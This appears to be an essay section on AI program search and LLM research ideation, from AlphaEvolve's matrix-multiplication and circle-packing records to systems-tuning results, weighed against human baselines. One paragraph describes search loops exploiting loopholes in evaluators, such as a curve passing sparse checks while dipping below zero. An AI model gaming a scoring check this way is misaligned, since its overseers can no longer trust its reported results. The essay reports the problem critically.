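Making more attempts helps only if they differ. Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and each prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, though the exact count depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, until the total number of distinct ideas practically stopped growing. Running the same system faster would only have brought it to that plateau sooner.

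Newer models also seem to have a narrow range. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 recent papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, they identified four to eight earlier papers that might have inspired it and gave those papers' titles and abstracts to nine language models. They asked each model to propose a new idea, then compared it with the idea in the actual paper.

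The models proposed connecting separate bodies of work more often than people did. Chen and colleagues classed 47 to 64 per cent of each model's ideas as attempts to do this, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main action in 34 per cent of their ideas and about 2 per cent of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main action in less than 1 per cent of the models' ideas and 9 per cent of the human ideas.

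This could matter for algorithms, because the late discoveries in multiplication, sorting and hashing all look more like replacements than combinations. Karatsuba replaced four products with three, Yaroslavskiy used two pivots instead of the usual one, and funnel hashing changed the order in which a program tries the slots. A searcher that rarely proposes replacing one part of a method may overlook such improvements, however many papers it has read.

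Longer reasoning made the models' ideas less varied. The share of bridging ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent for a small model, Qwen3-8B, and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't make their ideas more varied either.

Some of the difference may come from the study's design. The models were instructed to find gaps across the papers supplied, which encourages combining those papers, although Chen and colleagues report that other wordings gave similar results. The human ideas came from thousands of different teams, and a single researcher's ideas would probably also cover a narrower range. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Several of the models were small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more capable models, was the least narrow in its choice of problems.

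Different models appear to share some habits, which would limit how much using several of them widens the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues compared ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, built by different companies, generated from the same earlier papers. The two models' ideas were closer in meaning to each other than to the human idea. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's.

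Similar suggestions don't prove that two models make the same mistakes, and some of the similarity may be in the wording. But if models from different companies also miss the same improvements, a second model adds much less than an independent searcher would. Using the overlap between the two models' discoveries to estimate how many improvements remain in a field would also give too low a number.

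Language models thus suggest different research ideas from people, but much of the difference is that they rarely suggest some kinds of ideas that people do. In the two-searcher model, a searcher that lacks some human strengths gets no burst of discoveries unless it has other strengths to compensate. For language models, the obvious candidate for such a strength is their habit of connecting things, if enough of the connections are worth making.

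### Knowing many fields at once

A language model is trained on papers from nearly every speciality, which might help it find ideas that combine several of them. A hundred specialities form 4,950 pairs. A researcher who knows three specialities covers three pairs, so in principle fewer than 2,000 well-chosen researchers could cover nearly all the pairs. But there are 161,700 groups of three, and each of these researchers covers only one. People can probably find most of the easy connections between two specialities, at least where both are popular. A system with knowledge of all 100 would have a much larger advantage in finding ideas that need three or more, even if it reasoned exactly as people do.

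The study by Chen and colleagues provides little evidence about this advantage, because the papers they gave the models were already closely related, and the bridges the models proposed mostly joined neighbouring work. Bridging may be rare in the human papers because few scientists know enough fields, in which case the models are filling a real gap, or because scientists have learned that most combinations aren't worth the trouble. The high share of patents that combine existing technologies doesn't show which explanation is right, since an invention can combine technologies even if linking them wasn't the reason for the work.

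Christiano's doubts about crossing fields are specifically about deep learning. He expected even important innovations there to cut the computation needed by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, rather than the factor of 100 a commenter had suggested.

The commenter replied that AI might skip the gradual progress that Christiano expected, because a model that learns from papers in every field need not master one field before it starts combining them. It might learn to improve a Transformer at about the same time as it learned to combine one with "spiking" units, which imitate the brief electrical pulses of brain cells. As evidence, the commenter cited about 50 attempts with the image generator DALL-E 2, which seemed to draw unlikely combinations, such as a Japanese woodblock print of a cat in a virtual-reality headset, as easily as ordinary ones.

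The commenter was probably right that models don't need to spend a long time learning a single field before proposing combinations, since current models propose them constantly. But looking right is enough for a picture and not for a new training method, which has to work. The AI's ideas scored lower after experts carried them out, which suggests that a coherent proposal won't necessarily succeed.

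Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements can save much less computation together than their separate gains suggest. Seven techniques that each halved the computation would together cut it by a factor of 128 if their effects were independent, but may save far less if those effects overlap. This finding favours Christiano's modest estimate for deep learning, which is already a rich, crowded field that draws people from many others. It is weaker evidence about parts of computing where specialists seldom meet.

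Researchers could use Sourati and Evans's network of human authors to test how much breadth matters. For a large set of improvements found by AI systems, they could measure how far apart the ingredients of each one were in the network. Breadth would explain much of the AI's success if most of the improvements joined methods from distant communities. If most changed a single step within one well-studied speciality, breadth would explain little, and the AI's advantage would have to come from speed or from reasoning differently.

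## Experiments in which AI searches for better algorithms

When a research idea is a program, an automatic evaluator can run it, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the best. Researchers have tried this on old problems about algorithms, and several attempts have beaten records that had stood for decades. A new record shows that people had missed something. To learn whether they missed it because it is difficult for people to find, we also need to know how hard they had looked and how quickly they could match the record afterwards.

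### How program search works

In program search, an AI writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the AI revises the best ones. Google DeepMind introduced a version called FunSearch in 2023, which revised single functions of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, revises whole files and needs only thousands of suggestions from stronger models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop, which has roughly five steps:

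1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program to start from, and writes the evaluator.
2. The system picks some of the programs it has stored and includes them in a request to a language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The system stores the correct programs with the highest scores and returns to the second step.

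If AlphaEvolve kept only the few best programs, it would soon be revising near copies of a single idea. It can therefore develop several populations of programs separately, or keep programs that differ in length and complexity. This partly offsets language models' tendency to produce similar outputs.

Mathematicians often want an object rather than a program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the example of a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. For problems like this, they usually asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for the object. Each program runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow request to a language model can therefore start a fast conventional search through millions of candidates. Later programs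 continue from the best object so far, so a record may come from a chain of programs that search broadly at first and make fine adjustments near the end. Such records depend heavily on ordinary computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the model's ideas contributed.

The loop also depends on a good evaluator. Suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the evaluator checks its height at only 1,000 points. The search may settle on a curve that dips below zero between two of those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw several loopholes of this kind and had to design their evaluators carefully to close them.

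### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The best-known results concern matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the computing time in language models, computer graphics and physics simulations. To get one entry of the answer, you multiply the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then add up the results. For matrices with two rows and two columns, this takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough.

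Suppose the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen gets it by adding the products a(f − h) and (a + b)h, in which the ah terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but the first product also helps to calculate the bottom-right entry, and the second helps with the top-left one. Sharing products like this gives him all four entries from seven multiplications, though he needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four.

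That trade is worthwhile when the letters stand for large matrices instead of single numbers, because large matrices take much more work to multiply than to add. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes a million additions. As with Karatsuba's method, we can split large matrices into blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and use the trick again on each smaller product. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns then takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

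Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. Mathematicians have proved that two-by-two matrices need at least seven, but nobody has proved that four-by-four matrices need 49. If a method with 48 also worked when the entries were themselves matrices, applying it repeatedly would reduce the multiplications needed for two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices from 282 million to about 255 million.

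### AlphaTensor's 47 and AlphaEvolve's 48

In October 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero that treated the search for faster matrix multiplication algorithms as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array recording which pairs of numbers contribute to each entry of the product. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the array. The game ends when the array contains only zeros, and fewer moves earn a higher score. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from randomly generated examples, not from human writing.

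AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, which has just the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Any term that appears twice disappears, so unwanted terms can cancel in more ways. In ordinary arithmetic, it did not improve on 49 multiplications.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a method for multiplying matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. The AlphaEvolve system developed a program to search for the method, rather than writing out the 48 products itself. The program begins with rough values for the numbers in a method and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve started from a bare outline of the program and, over 15 rounds of changes, revised the starting values, the measure of error and how the program made its adjustments. The final version found the new method.

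### What people and conventional programs did next

Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found their own method for multiplying four-by-four matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor had reduced the record for five-by-five matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96, and they modified its method to need only 95.

Their technique involves no machine learning. If a method uses the products xy and xz, it can use x(y + z) and xz instead, and subtract the second from the first wherever it needs xy. This leaves the number of products unchanged, but after many such random changes, two products sometimes become similar enough to merge, which saves a multiplication. Moosbauer and Michael Poole later restricted the search to symmetrical methods. By early 2025 they had found a way to multiply five-by-five matrices with 93 multiplications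 that was not limited to arithmetic modulo 2.

Igor Kaporin published a result similar to AlphaEvolve's in November 2024, before DeepMind announced its method, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique that also adjusts numbers to reduce an error. According to the references in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, he had checked a complex method with 48 multiplications that year, to within a computer's rounding error. In its announcement, DeepMind nevertheless called Strassen's method the best previously known for complex matrices.

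The two methods seem to be different. Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only ordinary fractions, and they report later work claiming that the same conversion is impossible for Kaporin's. They converted AlphaEvolve's method by finding a change of coordinates that removed the complex numbers while keeping all 48 products. Their version works in ordinary arithmetic but not modulo 2, because it divides by 2. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), they then looked for versions with smaller rounding errors.

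| Year | Searcher | Matrices | Arithmetic | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 4 × 4 | Any | 49 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 47 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 |
| 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer | 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 95 |
| 2024 | Kaporin | 4 × 4 | Complex | 48 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 4 × 4 | Complex | 48 |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 4 × 4 | Ordinary | 48 |

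Older methods for multiplying four-by-four matrices need as few as 46 multiplications, but they only work when the entries can be multiplied in either order. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd showed that ab + cd = (a + d)(b + c) − ac − bd. If a and c come from a row of the first matrix, and b and d from a column of the second, then ac is the same for every entry in that row of the result, and bd for every entry in that column. A program can calculate each of these products once and reuse it. For four-by-four matrices, the shared products take 16 multiplications and the rest take 32, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Both methods require cd to equal dc, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so they can't be used on matrices divided into blocks. The newer 48-multiplication record is valuable because it doesn't have this restriction, which is missing from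 headlines that give only the number.

The new method is also unlikely to speed up real programs soon. The fastest version that Dumas and colleagues give takes about 7n^2.79 operations for matrices with n rows, including additions. A version of Strassen's method from 2017 takes about 5n^2.81. If programs applied each method recursively down to single numbers, the new method would need fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with billions of rows.

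Kauers and Moosbauer matched or beat two of AlphaTensor's best results in days, although AlphaTensor had seemed a good candidate for a searcher that reasons differently from people because it learned by playing. Kaporin used an established technique to reach 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve did. AlphaEvolve's method also looks fairly familiar. Certain transformations change only the order of its 48 products, and Dumas and colleagues list similar symmetries in several methods that people found, including Strassen's.

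By contrast, neither AlphaTensor nor AlphaEvolve beat the record for three-by-three matrices, a method with 23 multiplications that Julian Laderman found in 1976. Other researchers later used SAT programs to find more than 17,000 different methods with 23 multiplications, but none with 22. This may be the minimum, but the pattern also fits the idea that AI did best where people and their programs had searched less. I think these systems drew attention to a neglected problem more than they found anything alien. They did help people make further progress, since Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's five-by-five method.

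### Shorter sorting routines

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2023, searched for short machine-code routines that sort between three and five items. Large sorting programs use these routines repeatedly on small pieces of a list. AlphaDev built each routine one instruction at a time and learned from whether it sorted correctly and quickly. It shortened the routine for three items from 18 instructions to 17 by leaving out part of a comparison that earlier steps had made unnecessary. It also shortened the routine for five items from 46 instructions to 42. Developers added the results to a widely used C++ library.

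Yudkowsky hoped a sense for code would catch redundant steps like these, but ordinary methods could catch them too. Within two months, Cassio Neri had published a routine for sorting three items that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later found such routines with a conventional program that searches the possibilities systematically. AlphaDev showed that easy gains remained even in heavily used code, but a programmer with a suitable search program could have found them.

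### How often the search succeeds

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. One improvement concerned how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

AlphaEvolve's success rate of one in five is impressive for problems that were still open. The rate may be higher among problems that left room for improvement, since some of the solutions it matched may already be the best possible. But DeepMind chose the problems, and program search only suits problems with answers that a computer can score, so the rate is weak evidence of how common easy gains are in computing as a whole.

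Georgiev and colleagues, whose team included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved. They reported all of them, including those they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most, improved on several, and fell short on others. The team concluded that it was good at finding things already "within reach of current mathematics", which people had missed because finding the right mix of standard ideas took too much time. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

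This describes speed and breadth, in the terms used earlier, and one of their examples supports it. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a set in four dimensions slightly smaller than the best known. Most of it was identical, apart from trivial differences in notation, to a construction mathematicians had already published. The researchers had not shown AlphaEvolve that paper, though its language model might have learned about the construction in training.

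On one problem, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars, although it needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model missed the most elaborate solutions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using the expensive model alone, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied. Variety helps in this kind of search because an evaluator can easily discard the bad suggestions.

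### Help from people who know the subject

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and a good piece of advice almost always improved the result significantly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to state their goals and design scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Problems that need only a few hours of preparation are probably those that mathematicians have already stated precisely.

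Telling an AI that a better result is possible can help, even without telling it how to get there. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to choose as few points as possible from a q × q grid while satisfying a geometric condition. At first it left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q. When they ran it again and told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, it immediately did much better and eventually left out that many. For a grid with about 10,000 points on each side, that is roughly ten times as many, ignoring constant factors.

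AlphaEvolve made no discovery here, because mathematicians already knew that the better result was possible. But the experiment does suggest another reason why Kauers and Moosbauer were so quick. After AlphaTensor beat 49, they knew that improvements existed. If knowing that there is something to find makes a search easier, an AI's first success in a field could lead to a series of human ones.

### Proving that a problem is hard

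Program search can also help prove limits on what algorithms can achieve. Georgiev and colleagues mention that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to get new results about approximate solutions. One concerns the "metric" travelling salesman problem, in which going directly from one city to another is never longer than making a detour. Every known exact method is slow, so people often settle for a route that is slightly too long. Researchers had proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a route less than 1/116 longer than the shortest one, unless a large class of problems they believe to be hard turns out to be easy. The new proof raises this bound to 1/110.

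Such proofs translate one problem into another, using small building blocks called gadgets. A computer can check whether a gadget has the required properties, so AlphaEvolve could search for better ones while people supplied the rest of the argument. The improvement is small, from 0.86 to 0.91 per cent, and the overall approach is old. But the result widens the range of problems that program search can help with, because a proof about every possible algorithm depended partly on finding one good gadget.

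### Cutting every edge of a cube

A problem about cubes shows more clearly what people added. An ordinary cube has 12 edges, and three flat cuts through its middle, one in each direction, are enough to cut them all. A cube in n dimensions needs no more than n cuts. In 1971 a construction by the computer scientist Michael Paterson showed that five cuts are enough in six dimensions, which means about 5n/6 are enough in general. Nobody improved on this for more than fifty years.

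In *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026) cut all 5,120 edges of a ten-dimensional cube with eight cuts. This lowers the general upper bound for an n-dimensional cube to about 4n/5 cuts, or from 50 to 48 in 60 dimensions. They had first spent over a year on their own search program, which left six edges uncut. They then tried the AI systems OpenEvolve, an open-source program that works like AlphaEvolve, and CPro1, which asks a language model for many different strategies and writes a program for each.

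| Method | Edges cut (of 5,120) |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own program | 5,114 |
| OpenEvolve | 5,100 |
| OpenEvolve, told to use groups of equal numbers | 5,112 |
| CPro1 | 5,114 |
| CPro1 with changes by the researchers | 5,120 |

CPro1 had produced both main ingredients in separate runs. A run on small cubes wrote an efficient search program that gives more weight to edges that stay uncut for a long time. A run on larger cubes found a good partial solution in 15 dimensions. Each cut is described by a list of numbers, and in this solution the first 13 numbers were the same in every cut. The researchers noticed this pattern, built it into the efficient program, fixed one more value and tried different settings until they had cut every edge.

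The clue had been available since 1971, because Paterson's solution also has this pattern if you write it in the right form, but Soiffer and colleagues saw this only in hindsight. They thought it possible, perhaps probable, that they would eventually have succeeded without AI. They said the AI mainly helped by providing many more ideas to look at in a short time.

Language models often suggest connections between separate ideas, so it is a little surprising that people had to make this one. This may be partly because CPro1 did not compare results across runs. It also used o4-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might well have found the pattern. The experiment shows that these particular systems needed help, but not that AI always will.

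### Twenty-seven circles and weak baselines

Another long-standing record fell in August 2026, this one for placing 27 circles in a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), the company's system, built on the language model Claude, reached a sum of 2.685979. That is about 0.023 per cent more than the previous record of 2.685350, which D. W. Cantrell had posted on an internet forum in 2011. The old arrangement had two equal circles on either side of a diagonal, and the new one has a single larger circle on the diagonal.

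The system wrote its own search program without a person suggesting a method. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, finding the best radii becomes a much easier problem that a computer can solve exactly with linear programming, which has been a standard technique for decades. The program used this fact, so it only had to search over the positions of the centres, starting from many random layouts.

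Cognizant tested each version of the program 50 times. The first version, which cost about $2.48 to produce, found the record arrangement in five attempts (10 per cent). After about $12 of further self-improvement, the program found it in seven (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The repeated revision therefore added little or nothing here. Soiffer and colleagues cite other research which found that some of AlphaEvolve's results did not need its evolutionary loop either.

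If a program that costs $2.48 can break the record for 27 circles, the improvement was easy for that system. It may have been just as easy for a programmer who knew linear programming and was interested in the problem. As with Karatsuba's method, the record's age is little evidence that it was hard to beat, because hardly anyone may have been trying. The same system only matched the best known result for 26 circles, a case several AI groups had already worked on, and fell short for larger numbers of circles, possibly for lack of computing time.

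This is the problem of weak baselines. An AI can look better than it is because few people have tried to improve the earlier result, because nobody has given conventional programs the same computing time, or because the researchers overlooked a better result, as happened with Kaporin's paper. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agentic Researcher* that an AI told to search the literature still cannot guarantee that its ideas are new, and they make the researcher responsible for checking. Checking matters even more when a company runs AI on long lists of open mathematical problems, since nobody is an expert on all of them.

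Records set by AI are often broken again soon afterwards, which also suggests that the earlier baselines were weak. If the first AI record had achieved most of the possible improvement, later searchers would have found it much harder to beat. Georgiev and colleagues report that some of AlphaEvolve's first results had already been beaten. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems.

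The improvements are real even if the baselines were weak, and they can be useful whether or not an engineer could have found them. Google, for example, reports using AlphaEvolve's finds in its own data centres. But a weak baseline makes an improvement poorer evidence that AI finds different things easy than people do. To test that claim, researchers could choose a list of problems in advance and give each one to an AI system and to a specialist with conventional search programs, with the same computing budget and the same number of weeks. Improvements that only the AI found would be much better evidence than beating another old record, especially if the specialists still could not find them when told that they existed.

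## Experiments in which AI speeds up working software and AI training

If easy gains survive mainly where people have searched least, ordinary working software should contain more of them than the famous open problems that mathematicians compete to solve. The rules that schedule jobs in a company's data centre, for example, get attention only from the engineers who maintain them, who usually have more urgent work.

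Searching also takes a lot of work. Compilers rely on hand-written rules of thumb to decide which optimizations to apply, and *Magellan*, presented at the 2025 LLVM Developers' Meeting, describes tuning them as slow and labour-intensive. The best settings depend on the hardware and the workload, so engineers have to search again when either changes.

Suppose a better rule would save a company $1,000 a year in computing costs. That doesn't justify a week of an engineer's time, but it does justify an automated search that costs $15. Engineers may know how to find such a gain and still not pursue it. An AI could find it without reasoning differently from people, because it only has to be cheaper.

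### Ten problems in computer systems

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried program search on 11 research problems about making databases, networks and data centres run faster or more cheaply. They work mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, and had published some of the best human solutions themselves, so they knew those baselines well. They chose this field because its solutions are easy to check. A researcher can run a new scheduler on recorded workloads, time it, and confirm that it completed every job. The code to be changed is often short, and a simulator can often be used instead of the real system.

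Two months later, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported on ten problems, most of them the same as before. The researchers used newer language models and three open-source search programs. Each search took at most eight hours and cost at most $30, though the researchers also spent a few hours to a few days preparing each problem.

| Problem | Best reported result |
|---|---|
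| Correcting faulty network measurements | 11.8% better repair score |
| Planning data transfers between cloud companies | No improvement |
| Balancing load inside an AI model | 13 times faster, equally good balance |
| Assigning AI models to processors | 20.9% cheaper |
| Reordering tables for a language model to read | 3.9 times faster, similar quality |
| Scheduling database transactions in advance | 60% better than a greedy method |
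| Running jobs on cheap machines that may disappear | 7% higher savings on average |
| The same, with machines in several regions | 26% cheaper than a one-region method |
| Getting several AI agents to work together | 7% better |
| Controlling congestion in a data-centre network | 49% shorter queues |

The AI's method for using cheap machines is one such improvement. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at discounts of 60 to 90 per cent, but can take them back at any moment, and moving a job to another machine takes time. The best published method tries to keep a job progressing at an even rate, so when the job falls behind, it uses any cheap machine it can get, including one likely to be taken back before the job has made much progress. The AI's method tracks how long cheap machines have been lasting and, if there is enough time before the deadline, waits for a stable one.

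An engineer with a few free weeks might well have thought of this. But the search did better when it started from a simple greedy method than from the best published one. Starting from the published method seems to have kept the search close to the existing design. Human researchers who try to improve the best published method may get stuck in the same way.

The table makes these searches look more reliable than they are. Cheng and colleagues also ran each of six pairings of a search program with a language model three times and averaged the scores. On two of the ten problems, planning data transfers and getting AI agents to work together, none of the six averages reached the human score. On the problem about cheap machines, only two did. The paper gives inconsistent figures for several problems, such as 17 and 26 per cent for the version with several regions, apparently because some numbers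 date from October.

Some of the baselines were weak too. Nobody had published a method for choosing machines in several regions or for scheduling a whole batch of transactions in advance. A strong published method does exist for scheduling transactions as they arrive, and the AI only reproduced it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the language model had seen their paper during training.

### Balancing load thirteen times faster

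The largest speed-up concerns a kind of language model called a mixture of experts. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. A company running the model spreads the experts over many graphics processors (GPUs). If one GPU holds several heavily used experts, the other GPUs have to wait for it. A balancing program therefore makes extra copies of heavily used experts and rearranges all the experts when demand changes.

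The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a balancing program that sorts the experts by workload, then gives each one in turn to the least busy GPU that still has room. It makes these choices one at a time in a Python loop, which is slow, and takes 693 milliseconds. The researchers also had access to a leading AI company's unpublished program, which balances the load equally well in 19.5 milliseconds.

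Cheng and colleagues explained in October that the unpublished program assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. Suppose six experts have workloads of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and there are three GPUs. Assigning them in the same direction in both rounds gives the GPUs totals of 90, 70 and 50. If the second round goes in the opposite direction, the first GPU gets 60 and 10, the second 50 and 20, and the third 40 and 30, so each has a total of 70. A formula gives each expert's position, so the computer can calculate all the positions at once instead of looping.

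The AI started from DeepSeek's program. It replaced the loops with calculations on whole tables of numbers and found the zigzag on its own. At first the zigzag didn't help much, and sometimes it made the balance worse. The large gain came when the search began using it in several stages of the calculation instead of only the first. In October, the resulting program took 3.7 milliseconds. By December, the best one took 1.51 milliseconds, which is 13 times faster than the unpublished program and about 460 times faster than DeepSeek's.

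The 13-fold figure is the fairer of the two, but it should still be read with care. At least one human team had already found the main idea, which the AI applied more thoroughly. The AI probably hadn't seen that team's code, so it rediscovered the idea independently, but the idea was one that people can find. We also don't know how hard the company's engineers had tried. If the program runs once a minute, saving another 18 milliseconds frees only 0.03 per cent of the GPUs' time, so they may have sensibly stopped at 19.5 milliseconds. The 13-fold speed-up was probably not typical either, since the search program credited with it scored slightly lower on average than the human one.

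Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the AI's success to its breadth of knowledge. One of its programs set the number of copies of each expert using an eighteenth-century method for dividing seats in the US Congress among states. If three experts deserve 4.6, 3.3 and 2.1 copies out of ten, the method first gives them 4, 3 and 2, then gives the remaining copy to the expert with the largest fraction left over. Few specialists in GPU software would think of this method, but people supplied much of the connection. The paper also describes a search that had stalled until the researchers suggested allocating copies in proportion to demand, which led the model to the method.

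### Fast parts of slow systems

When one part of a system becomes faster, the gain for the whole depends on how much of the running time that part took. By Amdahl's law, if the part took a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one. If a part takes 5 per cent of the time, making it 13 times as fast saves 4.6 per cent overall, and no speed-up of that part could save more than 5 per cent.

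Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. The piece of code that does the multiplication, called a kernel, became 23 per cent faster, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent. The kernel must have taken about 4 or 5 per cent of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would save only about another 4 per cent. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

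The same announcement gives results for other parts of Google's systems. A simple scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in a future chip. It sped up a version of FlashAttention, a kernel used in Transformers, by up to 32.5 per cent by changing low-level instructions. Engineers rarely edit these instructions because compilers have already optimized them.

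In May 2026 Google DeepMind added that AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Similar work had previously taken people months. A change to Google's Spanner database cut the extra data it writes by 20 per cent, and new compiler strategies cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

All these figures come from Google, which announces its successes but not the searches that found nothing. The figures support the premise that worthwhile gains remain even in software that a rich company has good reason to tune. The advantage Google describes is mostly speed, with days of automated experiments replacing weeks of expert work.

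Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, sped up the training and use of some of its models about fourfold. These gains may be larger because fewer specialists had worked on their code, although Google presumably picked its most impressive customers. According to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager, AlphaEvolve has been generally available since July 2026. If many companies use it, they could make such gains quickly and leave fewer for later systems.

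Amdahl's law also applies to research. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, 31 doctoral students said that they spent 21.5 per cent of their research time designing algorithms and 20.1 per cent evaluating them. Program search automates these two stages. If both stages took no time, a project would still take 58 per cent as long as before, so research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on choosing problems, building ways to test solutions, and writing papers.

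### Rules for how long a model should think

AI research also has many hand-written rules that nobody has tuned thoroughly. A language model often does better on a hard question if it makes many attempts and gives the most common answer, but this takes a lot of computation. To limit this, researchers have written rules for when to start another attempt, when to abandon one, and when to stop. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTTS, a system that uses an AI to write such rules.

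Zheng and colleagues recorded 128 attempts at each problem in advance, along with the answer the language model would have given at regular points in each attempt, so that they could test rules without running the model again. A candidate rule only had to choose which recordings to continue and when to stop. The coding agent Claude Code then went through five rounds of writing a rule, seeing where it failed and revising it. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

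Claude Code developed the rules on one year's problems from a mathematics competition, and the researchers tested them on the following year's problems and on another competition. On average, the lower-compute setting was as accurate as a vote among 64 attempts and used 69.5 per cent fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. But always making 64 attempts is wasteful, and a 2023 method had already improved on it by stopping once the answers agree clearly enough. Compared with that method, the setting used about 35 per cent fewer tokens on average, and most of that reduction came from the smaller models.

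| Model size (billions of parameters) | 2023 method: accuracy | 2023 method: tokens | AutoTTS: accuracy | AutoTTS: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23.2% | 617,000 | 21.8% | 254,000 |
| 1.7 | 34.3% | 594,000 | 38.6% | 344,000 |
| 4 | 60.2% | 333,000 | 59.8% | 349,000 |
| 8 | 62.8% | 486,000 | 61.1% | 379,000 |

AutoTTS did better on both accuracy and token use only for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. It did slightly worse on both for the 4-billion model, and for the largest of the four models it used fewer tokens but lost some accuracy. All four are small by current standards, so the experiment gives little reason to expect savings in the largest AI systems.

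In *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, The Decoder suggested that humans probably wouldn't have designed these rules. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that intuition would lead people to such a complicated combination. For instance, the rules base stopping partly on the recent trend in the evidence for an answer, and they are slow to abandon an attempt. But nobody gave human researchers the same recordings and an afternoon to experiment with them. The recordings, which were people's idea, may well have mattered more than the AI's way of reasoning, because they made an expensive experiment almost free.

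Such a discovery can also reduce the work needed to make later ones. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) describes a system for users with different needs for speed, cost and accuracy. The system starts each new search from rules found in earlier searches.

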